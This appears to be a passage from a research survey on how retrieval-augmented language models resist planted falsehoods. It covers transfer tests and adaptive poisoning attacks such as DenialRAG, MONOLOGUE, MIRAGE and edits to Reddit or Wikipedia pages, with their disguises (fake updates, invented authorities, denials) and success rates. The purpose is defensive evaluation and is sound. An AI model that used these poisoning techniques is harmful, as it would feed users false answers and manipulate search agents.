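| Type of source | The reader weighs unfamiliar kinds of source sensibly | It ignores them or treats them all alike |
| Share of bad passages | The reader accepts nearly everything when nearly everything is accurate | It rejects a fixed proportion of what it receives |
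| Longer or live search | More searching brings more evidence and no more deference | The reader stops early or gives in to later results |

Raw scores can mislead because the new condition may be easier or harder for every reader. It is fairer to compare improvements:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{improvement in the new condition}}{\text{improvement in the training condition}}$$

Each improvement is the difference between the trained reader's result and the same baseline's result under the same condition. If training cuts deference from 60% to 20% on familiar text and from 70% to 50% on new text, the reader keeps half its improvement on new text.

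The next table shows which of the trained models described so far have faced each change.

| What changes | Tested | Difference from training |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Knowledgeable-R1, EchoSpec, Amiraz and colleagues | Other sets of general-knowledge questions |
| Writer | EchoSpec, ATM, Hong and colleagues | Another language model |
| Writer and kind of falsehood | Kanaan and colleagues | Real scams and false claims instead of generated notices |
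| Kind of falsehood | Hong and colleagues | Rewritten passages instead of swapped names, and the reverse |
| Search engine | EchoSpec | Two other engines, same Wikipedia |
| Type of source | Schuster and colleagues | Agencies and social media users instead of newspapers and private people |
| Share of bad passages | Knowledgeable-R1 | 1% false in training, all false in the test |
| Longer search | EchoSpec | Up to eight searches instead of four |
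| Live search | None | – |

### New questions on familiar ground

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* reports a version of Knowledgeable-R1 trained on HotpotQA and tested on two other sets of multi-step questions, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Each question came with five passages that mixed useful evidence with distractors. The passages contained no planted false answers, so the test measures transfer to new questions but not to new falsehoods.

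The table gives accuracy in per cent, first for ordinary GRPO and then for Knowledgeable-R1. It shows separately the questions the untrained model could answer from memory. The last column is calculated from the published figures, using the same method as the earlier estimate of overcorrection.

| Reader and question set | All questions | Remembered | Not remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA (training set) | 27.9 → 31.5 | 66.5 → 78.5 | 17.7 → 19.0 |
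| Qwen2.5-7B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 34.0 → 37.5 | 55.4 → 66.7 | 26.6 → 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MuSiQue | 11.8 → 12.0 | 45.3 → 67.0 | 10.3 → 9.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA (training set) | 34.8 → 37.1 | 73.2 → 83.6 | 24.8 → 24.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 41.2 → 45.4 | 68.9 → 81.7 | 33.8 → 35.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MuSiQue | 16.6 → 14.7 | 61.7 → 71.1 | 13.6 → 11.0 |

Knowledgeable-R1 and GRPO both beat the untrained model on every dataset. Knowledgeable-R1 kept its full lead over GRPO on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but on MuSiQue the lead nearly disappeared for Qwen, and Llama did worse with Knowledgeable-R1 than with GRPO. Qwen2.5-14B showed the same pattern, scoring 3.3 points higher with Knowledgeable-R1 than with GRPO on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 0.1 points lower on MuSiQue.

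On questions the untrained models could answer from memory, Knowledgeable-R1 led by 9 to 22 points on every dataset, including MuSiQue. On the other questions, it ranged from 1.9 points ahead to 2.6 points behind. The main effect that carried over was a readiness to answer from memory. This helped little on MuSiQue overall because the untrained models could answer only 4 to 6% of its questions that way.

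Yang and colleagues trained EchoSpec's agents on questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, then tested them on ordinary questions from seven sets, with an unaltered Wikipedia. The share of the agents' answers that were correct rose by 8.7 and 9.7 points on the two sets used in training. It rose by 9.3 and 11.6 points on two multi-step sets not used in training, but by only 1.6 to 3.5 points on three other new sets with simpler questions. The benefit therefore depended on how many steps a question took, not on whether its set had appeared in training.

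One of the unfamiliar questions asks where the composer of the song "A House Is Not a Motel" died. The composer was Arthur Lee of the rock band Love, but a search for Arthur Lee's place of death returned a British politician of the same name who died in Gloucestershire. Two search agents answered Gloucestershire, while the EchoSpec agent searched again for "Arthur Lee musician" and answered Memphis, Tennessee. No one had tampered with these pages, so checking an intermediate step also helped where no echoes had been planted.

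All of these sets cover general knowledge, and *Latent Fact-Checking* (2026) suggests that claims further from the training data could be harder. It derives a vector from a model's internal activity to separate true claims from false ones, then applies that vector to other collections of claims. A vector from AVERITEC, whose claims depend on retrieved documents, lost up to 20% of its accuracy on a second collection. Vectors from two collections of free-standing claims lost only 5 to 10% when each was applied to the other collection. Training a reader also ties claims to documents, so the reader may lose accuracy on new collections too, although a single vector is much cruder than a fine-tuned model.

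### New writers and falsehoods written by people

EchoSpec's agents resisted echoes from Phi-4 less well than echoes from Qwen3-32B, which wrote their training pages. Training cut the 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent's deference by 38.1 points when Qwen3-32B wrote the echoes and by 21.7 points, or 57% as much, when Phi-4 did. After training, the Llama agent also deferred more often to Phi-4's echoes (37.7% of questions) than to Qwen3-32B's (23.6%).

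The Qwen agent's skill at searching past echoes transferred to Phi-4's echoes better than its skill at recognising that a bare claim was not evidence. It found the primary passage almost as often among Phi-4's echoes (24.0% of attempts) as among Qwen's (27.7%). But when it failed to find the passage, it abstained only half as often with Phi-4's echoes, on 15.2% of questions instead of 30.6%. Adding a filter could reduce this weakness, since the agent combined with TrustRAG deferred to Phi-4's echoes on only 15.5% of questions.

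The clearest evidence on new kinds of falsehood is still Hong and colleagues' classifier, which handled both swapped names and rewritten passages only when it was trained on both.

Every false passage in these tests came from a program or a language model. Kanaan and colleagues came closest to testing on falsehoods from people. After balanced training on generated notices, their models acted on far fewer real scam messages and false claims, so protection learned from generated text carried over to falsehoods from people. But the researchers had adapted the messages for simulated tools, and the models had to choose whether to act rather than which passage to believe. Llama's improvement was also unstable across three training runs without the request for a credibility rating.

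Health would be a good subject for a stricter test because expert judgements already exist. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, used medical questions from two public evaluations in 2020 and 2021. Expert assessors had labelled human-written documents for each question as helpful, harmful or neutral. The researchers added documents in which a language model had inverted facts, introduced subtle inaccuracies or inserted misleading evidence. They also varied whether the user's question presupposed the right answer, the wrong one or neither.

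Adversarial documents substantially reduced the models' agreement with the correct answers, but the models stayed robust when helpful evidence was also present. The models resisted misinformation about COVID-19 better than other health misinformation, possibly because developers had trained them on that subject. A test with only COVID-19 questions would overstate a model's resistance to health misinformation in general.

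Amirshahi and colleagues tested existing models and did not train any. Their material would work well for testing a model trained to discount unreliable sources, because it includes both human-written and model-written falsehoods for the same questions. If the model deferred to one kind much more than the other, the failure would be due to the writer, since the subject is the same.

There is no result for the trained question-answering readers on false documents about subjects absent from training. Knowledgeable-R1 was tested on medical questions from China's licensing examination for pharmacists, where it scored 67.6% with Qwen2.5-7B, against 66.5% for GRPO. But it had trained on questions from the same examination, and its documents were irrelevant rather than false.

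### New search engines and longer searches

Yang and colleagues trained the agent with E5, a search engine that compares vectors, and then replaced E5 with BGE or BM25 without retraining the agent. BGE also compares vectors but uses a different encoder. BM25 is an older method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query. The table gives percentages for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with eight echoes.

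| Search engine | Deference, untrained | Deference, untrained with TrustRAG | Deference, EchoSpec | Primary found, EchoSpec | Accuracy, EchoSpec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 (used in training) | 58.8 | 22.8 | 28.9 | 25.8 | 16.7 |
| BGE | 61.7 | 20.7 | 29.4 | 26.0 | 15.2 |
| BM25 | 60.6 | 33.4 | 25.1 | 22.5 | 14.4 |

The agent kept its full reduction in deference with both new engines, and so did the Llama agent, at 30.5% with BGE and 24.0% with BM25. This is the strongest transfer result for any of these methods, but TrustRAG gave much weaker protection with BM25. The test is still close to training in other ways, because all three engines searched the same Wikipedia passages and echoes.

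A change of search engine can also make a reader look robust when it isn't. In *RAGuard*, Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) trained a retriever to rank false passages lower and compared it with plain BM25. With no defence, BM25 had an attack success rate of zero when up to 20% of the material was poisoned, and 1.1% when 30% was. The trained retriever still had a rate of 7.2% when only 10% was poisoned. They conclude that their false passages exploit engines that compare vectors, so any reader placed behind BM25 would have passed this test. A transfer test should therefore report how often false passages reach the reader. In EchoSpec's case, the untrained model's deference of 60.6% shows that the echoes reached it.

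Many tests can't measure how well a model handles an unfamiliar search engine because their retrieval is fixed. Chen and colleagues designed the search tool in SelectBench to return the same text whatever the model types, so that differences between searches wouldn't affect their comparison. Knowledgeable-R1 receives the passages supplied with each question set.

When the search limit for EchoSpec's agent rose from four to eight, its deference with eight echoes was 29.8%, and it found the primary passage in 28.1% of attempts, up from 25.8%. The agent remained robust, but its average number of searches rose only from 2.81 to 3.07, so the result is weak evidence of how an agent that runs fifty searches would behave.

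No one has published a test of any of the trained readers on live web pages. Yang and colleagues name the obstacles: rankings change from day to day, site owners manipulate them, and attackers can compromise a source that used to be reliable. Moving to the live web also changes the subject, the writers and the search engine at once, whereas most of these tests change one thing at a time.

### New types of source

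Schuster and colleagues taught their model to resist repetition by newspapers and private individuals, and this resistance carried over to government agencies and social media users. They trained the model on conflicts about 12 fictional people, places or things and tested it on conflicts about 361 others, with a new random split in each of seven runs.

However, the new source types closely resemble the old ones. An agency is an institution, like a newspaper, and a social media user is an individual, like a private person. The tables, the question templates and the choice between two answers stayed the same. The published scores cover only the new types, so it is unknown how much of the performance on the old types carried over.

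A harder test would include sources whose credibility depends on the subject. In a 1951 credibility study that Schuster and colleagues cite, American participants trusted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines. A model that had learned to trust institutions over individuals would wrongly favor *Pravda*. Schuster and colleagues say they don't know whether their method works with more realistic conflicts, documents and tasks.

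### Rarer and more numerous falsehoods

False passages may be rarer or more common in use than they were in training. The experiments described earlier, which trained Knowledgeable-R1 with fewer false passages, cover the case where they are more common in use. Its lead over GRPO on false passages shrank from 17.0 points after training with 50% false passages to 9.3 with 25% and 3.0 with 1%.

The developers also raised the number of misleading passages per question from one to eight. Knowledgeable-R1's accuracy fell from 43.9% to 40.1%, and GRPO's from 26.9% to 25.4%. These drops may be small because a single misleading passage already causes most of the errors, or because the readers' correct answers come from memory.

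### Separating transfer from chance

The lead of 3.0 points at 1% shows why such comparisons need a statistical test. The published percentages imply that Knowledgeable-R1 answered 103 of 594 questions correctly and GRPO 85. Both readers received the same questions, so the test should use only those where exactly one of them was right. If $b$ questions went to one reader and $c$ to the other, the probability of so uneven a split by chance is

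$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

If the readers disagreed on only 40 questions, split 29 to 11, then $p$ is about 0.006 and the lead is probably real. If they disagreed on 140 questions, split 79 to 61, the lead is still 18 questions but $p$ is about 0.15. The overall percentages can be the same in both cases, so researchers need to publish the answers to individual questions or the result of a paired test.

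Measuring deference takes more questions than measuring accuracy, because deference is calculated only on questions the reader first answered correctly. EchoSpec's two test sets contain 1,114 questions, but the trained Qwen agent answered only about 300 of them correctly with the unaltered collection. At that sample size, a rate of 28.9% has a margin of about five points either way from sampling error alone. The lower deference with BM25 may therefore be due to chance, but the gap of nearly 20 points between the two writers is too large for chance to explain.

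A paired test on one trained model shows only that this model is better, because retraining with a different random seed may give a different result. EchoSpec's deference with eight echoes varied by ±4.5 points across three runs, but its Llama version was trained only once. Researchers should repeat training for both the new method and its baseline, then report the spread of results for each new condition.

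Testing many conditions also produces false successes. If a method has no effect and researchers try all seven changes at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one apparent success is $1-0.95^7$, or about 30% for independent tests. Schuster and colleagues and Kanaan and colleagues both use Holm's correction. It sorts the $m$ results from the smallest $p$ to the largest and accepts the $i$-th only if

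$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{0.05}{m-i+1}$$

stopping at the first failure. With seven tests, the smallest value must be at most 0.0071 and the next at most 0.0083. A pair of results at 0.004 and 0.012 would leave only one success. The small gain on SelectBench disappeared under a correction of this kind.

Researchers need to check for overlap between training and test items. Yang and colleagues made sure that no question appeared in both, but different questions can be based on the same article. A thorough check therefore also covers the answers, the supporting passages and the false claims. Holding out whole subjects, as Schuster and colleagues did with their fictional entities, is safer than comparing the wording of questions.

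### From small models to large ones

Most of this evidence comes from open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. With EchoSpec, deference was about 30% in models with 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters, which suggests that the method doesn't depend on one size. These sizes cover too narrow a range to predict the result for a model many times larger.

Size alone is unlikely to solve the problem, since the untrained Qwen model with 32 billion parameters followed echoes as often as the one with 7 billion. But the strongest commercial models differ in more than size, and some already trace sources to a shared origin without special training. They have less to gain from a method like EchoSpec. They also remember more, so a test on well-known facts would overstate how well they judge sources.

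Training the largest models this way also poses a practical problem, because they have no stronger model to learn from. EchoSpec's 7-billion-parameter agent learned best from demonstrations by a 32-billion-parameter model and much less from its own. It is unknown whether the largest models could write good enough demonstrations for themselves. The computing required need not prevent a test at intermediate sizes, as a full EchoSpec run on the small models took about two hours on four graphics processors.

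## Testing against attackers who imitate trustworthy writing

Most of the false passages in the tests so far came from writers who were not trying to defeat the reader model. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes the attack to get past it. If training has taught the reader model to distrust blogs and unsupported claims, the attacker will write passages that avoid resembling either.

### What the attacker controls and knows

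A threat model defines what an attacker can do, what the attacker knows and what counts as success. Recent attacks assume little access. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) allows the attacker one planted document of at most 100 words. The attacker knows the question and its correct answer, but nothing about the retriever, the reader or the defence.

In *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also let the attacker ask the system six questions beforehand to find out which sources it relies on. This probing may add little. With Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, the attack succeeded on 82% of questions with probing and 73% without it. The difference was smaller on HotpotQA and slightly negative on MS MARCO, a set of web search queries, and none of the three differences was statistically significant.

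An attack has to pass two stages, so its success rate is a product:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{returned}) \times P(\text{adopted} \mid \text{returned})$$

On Natural Questions, the retriever returned the planted document for 97 of 100 questions, and the reader adopted the false answer in 84.5% of those cases, for an overall attack success rate of 82%. Training a reader that receives fixed passages can lower only the rate at which it adopts false answers. Some researchers report that rate alone, so their figures look higher than overall success rates.

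The definition of a successful attack also varies. Zhurekbay and colleagues count any reply that contains the false answer, even if the reply mentions that answer only to reject it. Zhao and colleagues have a language model decide whether the reply endorses the false answer, and a manual check of 150 verdicts found 98% of them correct. They count a refusal as a failed attack, although a refusal would satisfy an attacker who only wants to keep people from the truth.

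### Why surface cues give the attacker a target

A cue is useful to a reader only if it is more common in true passages than in false ones. Its weight as evidence is the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{true passage})}{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{false passage})}$$

Suppose 60% of accurate passages cite an official record and 10% of false ones do. A citation then multiplies the odds that a passage is true by 6. If half of all false passages come from attackers who always include a citation, 55% of false passages have one, and the multiplier falls to about 1.1. If all false passages come from such attackers, it falls to 0.6, and a citation becomes a slight reason for doubt. A model trained on the original mixture would still treat a citation as strong evidence that a passage is true.

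An attacker needs only a few words to adopt a trustworthy tone, add citations or claim a consensus. Reader models respond to a passage's format and stated origin even before training, and training can make them respond to further cues that an attacker can copy or avoid, such as GPT-4o's style. EchoSpec's agents learned not to treat a short, unsupported claim as evidence, which gives an attacker a reason to invent support.

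Some cues are harder to fake than others. Anyone can cite an archive, but an attacker who can't edit the archive can't make its records agree with a false claim. A model that looks up the cited record uses a stronger cue than one that only notices the citation.

### False answers written as corrections

Zhurekbay and colleagues compared several kinds of planted text on eight models. They used 100 questions from each of three question sets, all of which the system had answered correctly before the attack. The table gives the success rate in per cent for six of the models, averaged over the question sets.

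| Model | Bare claim | Invented authorities | Update to older sources | Denial of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67.3 | 84.7 | 77.3 | 89.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.7 | 78.7 | 71.7 | 85.7 |
| GPT-4o | 34.0 | 52.0 | 45.7 | 52.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.7 | 63.0 | 84.3 | 69.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 38.0 | 78.7 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43.3 | 44.3 | 51.7 | 52.3 |

The last column shows DenialRAG, the team's own attack. To counter the reader's memory of the correct answer, it names that answer and explains it away as a common mistake. Removing the denial lowered the attack's success rate by an average of 17.1 points on the four models the team examined.

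The most effective disguise depends on the model. Invented authorities and denials mislead GPT-5.5 about as often as bare claims do, but apparent updates mislead it almost twice as often. Testing only denials would have made it look much safer than it is. Some of the 78.7% may be replies that give both the old and the new answer without endorsing the new one, since the scoring also counts those.

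*ToxicRAG* also presents the false answer as an update, and succeeded on 61 to 91% of questions with four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. On MS MARCO, the retriever returned a planted document for only 66% of questions, yet Llama-3-8B gave the attacker's answer on 62%, so it must have given that answer nearly every time it received a planted document. The exact rates are uncertain, because a second run with the same stated settings gave 71%, 70% and 56% on the three question sets, compared with 88%, 80% and 62% in the main experiment. The researchers also searched small samples of the original collections, with 115 to 9,139 genuine passages instead of millions.

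Zhao and colleagues' attack, MONOLOGUE, had to compete with the full collections. Its text describes the old answer as correct for its time and the false one as a later revision of the record. The table shows success rates in per cent with Llama-3.1-8B.

| Defence | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 82 | 40 |
| The reader reasons about its passages | 71 | 75 | 50 |
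| Separate answers from each passage, then a vote | 43 | 39 | 20 |
| The reader weighs the passages against its memory | 30 | 46 | 21 |

The rise from 40% to 50% on MS MARCO may be chance, because the 95% intervals overlap (31 to 50% and 40 to 60%). But asking the reader model to reason gave little protection. One likely cause is that the planted text includes its own explanation. When Llama wrongly answered that a season of the television series *Chicago Fire* had 24 episodes instead of 23, it justified this by repeating the planted document's claim about later studio records.

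Weighing passages against memory worked better, but it may overcorrect by rejecting accurate updates. An accurate notice that Baker now directs the museum has the same form as MONOLOGUE's text, since both present Adams as the former director. The reader can't tell the two apart by wording alone and has to check whether the cited record exists.

Zhurekbay and colleagues ran similar defences on six models. The next table shows the success rates, in per cent, averaged over those models and the three question sets.

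| Planted text | No defence | Sceptical instructions | TrustRAG filter | Separate answers and a vote | Check against memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | 52.6 | 30.3 | 49.7 | 18.9 | 30.8 |
| Invented authorities | 67.2 | 40.4 | 44.1 | 18.7 | 40.4 |
| Update | 73.7 | 42.1 | 60.9 | 19.7 | 39.2 |
| Denial | 75.9 | 46.6 | 44.1 | 18.0 | 47.3 |

With voting, all four kinds of text do about equally well. A planted document can determine the answer drawn from it but gets no extra votes for being persuasive. But an attacker who can plant several documents gets several votes, and voting works poorly for questions that need facts from more than one passage. The rates may also be nearly identical because short false answers appear by accident in replies that don't endorse them.

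The averages obscure large differences between models, so how effective a defence appears depends heavily on which model the researchers test. Sceptical instructions cut the success rate of denials from 69% to 22% on GPT-5.2, but only from 90% to 87% on Mistral-7B. With the check against memory, denials still succeeded 8% of the time on GPT-5.2 and 79% of the time on Mistral-7B.

### A changed fact in a genuine source's style

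Attackers often don't know what users will ask. In *MIRAGE*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) start from a genuine document, alter its facts while keeping its style, and use stand-in models to make the text easier to retrieve and more persuasive. They do this without using the real test questions. They ran 1,000 trials on each of three collections with GPT-4o mini as the reader, adding one altered document at a time. The last column is the product of the other two.

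| Collection | Returned among five passages (%) | Adopted when returned (%) | Overall success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical literature | 75.7 | 78.3 | 59 |
| Financial reports | 99.7 | 95.8 | 96 |
| World events | 100.0 | 74.8 | 75 |

These figures are for attacks on a single fact. When one document had to mislead readers about many facts, overall success fell to 16–19%.

Giving the reader 20 biomedical passages instead of five left the attack's overall success rate essentially unchanged, at about 60%. When the reader received the altered document with more genuine evidence alongside it, it adopted the false answer in 62.8% of cases, down from 78.3%. But the retriever also returned the altered document for more questions, 95.1% instead of 75.7%.

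Screening or paraphrasing the altered documents didn't help much either. When GPT-4o mini was asked to sort altered biomedical documents from genuine ones, it caught 2.6% of MIRAGE's. It caught every document from an older attack that inserts strings of odd tokens, so it could detect strange text but rarely noticed a false claim in normal prose. Paraphrasing each retrieved document before the reader saw it lowered adoption by only four points, because a paraphrase preserves the false claim.

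Training can't help a model that lacks the relevant fact and can't detect anything wrong with the text, as with the two matching newspaper reports on the village mill. The model needs the original document and a reason to prefer it.

### True pages and trusted sites

A model can also answer incorrectly when every document is accurate. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted true documents that answered a similar but different question from the one asked. In their example, someone asks which film officially won the Oscar for Best Picture. The agent finds an accurate page about the film first announced as the winner and gives that film as its answer.

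The test covered three models and four sets of 100 difficult questions, with each question run three times with and without the extra documents. Adding the documents lowered accuracy by an average of 5.9 percentage points across the 12 combinations of model and question set. The largest drop was from 69.3% to 52.0%, for Tongyi DeepResearch on xbench. But Gemini 3 Flash improved from 43.0% to 52.3% on one set, apparently because a related fact can be a useful clue.

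Recognising the mismatch doesn't always prevent the error. When asked for a chemical compound's identification number, Tongyi recognised that the 325.8 in a planted document was a molecular weight, but then searched for a compound with that weight and returned the wrong number.

To avoid this problem, the reader has to check that a passage answers the question asked. Training it to detect falsehoods doesn't address the problem, because the documents contain none. When GPT-5 mini was instructed to state exactly what each piece of evidence supports, the rate at which it gave the nearby answer fell from 20.7% to 14.3%. Its accuracy with the planted documents barely changed (52.0% and 53.7%), so it seems to have made other errors in place of most of those it avoided. Among the training methods described earlier, RbFT comes closest to teaching this check, because one of its labels is for passages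 that are possibly relevant but unhelpful.

Other attacks use sites that readers have good reason to trust. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied pages that anyone can edit or comment on, such as Wikipedia articles and Reddit threads. Such pages made up 17 to 23% of the URLs that three open research agents retrieved for 176 questions on 11 topics. The same few pages came up repeatedly. For example, one agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

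The researchers simulated additions to these pages without changing the live web. Each addition mentioned an invented product or business on a single page, in as few as 13 words. When the search engine returned the altered text, the mention appeared in the finished report in 38 to 51% of runs. The search engine returned that text in only 57 to 76% of runs, so the overall rate was somewhere between 22 and 39%. When the agents received whole Reddit threads, the planted text made up at most 4% of what they read, but the mention still appeared in the report in 30 to 53% of the runs where the threads included it.

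A model that rates whole sites would be no safer, since the rest of the page is genuine and often useful. Looking for disagreement between sources wouldn't help much either. The researchers' example is an invented Mexican restaurant in Austin, Texas, and no accurate page would deny that it exists. An agent could protect itself by finding a second, independent source that mentions the restaurant before recommending it. Blocking all user-generated pages stopped the attack but made the reports worse.

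### Warning agents while the attacks evolve

Operators can describe known attacks to an agent and tell it to watch for them. In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings against an adaptive attacker, a program that kept a pool of up to ten attack strategies. It revised the pool over three rounds by comparing the attempts that had worked with those that hadn't. In each round, the agents faced the new attacks first with only the previous round's warning, and then with a warning that described the current attacks.

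Wang and colleagues attacked search agents built on five models, testing each on 100 questions from each of three multi-step question sets. They counted two kinds of harm. In adoption, the agent used the forged document as valid evidence. In conflict-caused refusal, it declined to answer because it couldn't reconcile the forged document with the genuine ones. The table shows average percentages over the 15 combinations of model and question set.

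| Round and warning | Adoption | Refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no warning | 26.7 | 47.9 | 74.6 |
| 1, warned of current attacks | 17.3 | 44.5 | 61.8 |
| 2, previous warning | 15.7 | 48.5 | 64.2 |
| 2, warned of current attacks | 15.5 | 45.0 | 60.5 |
| 3, previous warning | 16.1 | 49.1 | 65.2 |
| 3, warned of current attacks | 17.3 | 47.7 | 64.9 |

The first warning cut adoption by about nine points, and later warnings did not reduce it further. Refusals stayed close to half of all questions throughout. They are less harmful than false answers, but they let an attacker block a correct answer by planting one contradiction. Under Pham Van and Tran's scoring rule, the agent loses a point for each correct answer blocked.

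Testing only a fixed attack would have made warnings look more effective. AuthChain, which relies on invented authorities, affected 55.7% of answers before its warning and 37.5% after it. That 18-point drop is larger than any produced by a warning against the evolving attacks.

The models also differed widely in how they responded to a general warning, which evidently made some usefully cautious but led others to refuse to answer. With GLM-5.1 on HotpotQA, the first warning raised the share of correct answers free of the forged document's influence from 30% to 82%, and the share stayed between 78% and 82% in later rounds. DeepSeek-V3.2 never exceeded 21% on the same questions under attack, mostly because it refused to answer.

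The attacker in these experiments learned from complete records of the agents' reasoning, an advantage most real attackers lack. The defence changed only the prompt, so it was weaker than training the model would have been.

### What a sound adaptive test requires

None of the seven teams behind these attacks reports a test on a reader known to have been trained to discount unreliable sources. They attacked off-the-shelf models, some with added instructions, filters or voting. Zhao and colleagues' test of InstructRAG, a defence that makes the reader reason about its passages, may be an exception, but they don't specify whether they fine-tuned the reader for it or only prompted it. Zhurekbay and colleagues used the same name for sceptical instructions in the prompt.

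The trained readers have been tested against other attacks, but those attacks were not adapted to them. ATM's attacker did learn from its reader, but only as part of training.

Each reader's training suggests where it might fail. Knowledgeable-R1 would probably resist denials and false updates about facts it remembers but be much easier to mislead about facts it doesn't. EchoSpec's agents learned to follow the primary passage even when someone had edited it, so a document that resembles a primary source, like MIRAGE's, could exploit that training. Reusing text written for another model can't confirm either prediction.

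A sound test therefore starts with an attacker who works on the trained reader itself, learns from each failure and has a stated number of attempts. Suppose each new document has a 5% chance of misleading the reader on a given question, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $m$ documents succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.05)^m$$

which is 64% for 20 attempts. A reader with a 5% failure rate in a test of single attempts may offer little protection against a patient attacker.

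A low success rate may also mean the attack was weak. The same attacker should therefore get the same number of attempts against the untrained reader. Text tailored to the trained reader should mislead it at least as often as ready-made text does. If it doesn't, the search for a better attack has failed, and the low rate is not evidence of robustness.

As in Huang's proposal, the test should pair every false update with a true one. The two should also use similar words, and the true one needs supporting evidence that the reader model can find and the attacker can't edit. Some questions should concern facts the model doesn't remember. Zhurekbay and colleagues' selection makes such questions unlikely. The attacks should use several disguises and include true documents that answer a different question.

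Researchers should report correct answers, adopted falsehoods, other errors and refusals separately, along with how often the planted document reached the model. If attackers develop their strategies on one set of questions, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the final test should use a different set. A second team that had no part in the training should also try to mislead the model.

The number of questions limits how strong a claim of robustness can be. If an attack fails on all $n$ questions, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, is

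$$\frac{1.96^2}{n + 1.96^2}$$

An attack that never succeeds on 100 questions, the usual number per question set in these studies, could still have a success rate as high as 3.7%, or about one question in 27. Lowering this bound to 1% takes about 380 questions.

Finally, the trainer should retrain the reader on the successful attacks together with honest updates, and let the attacker start again, for several rounds.
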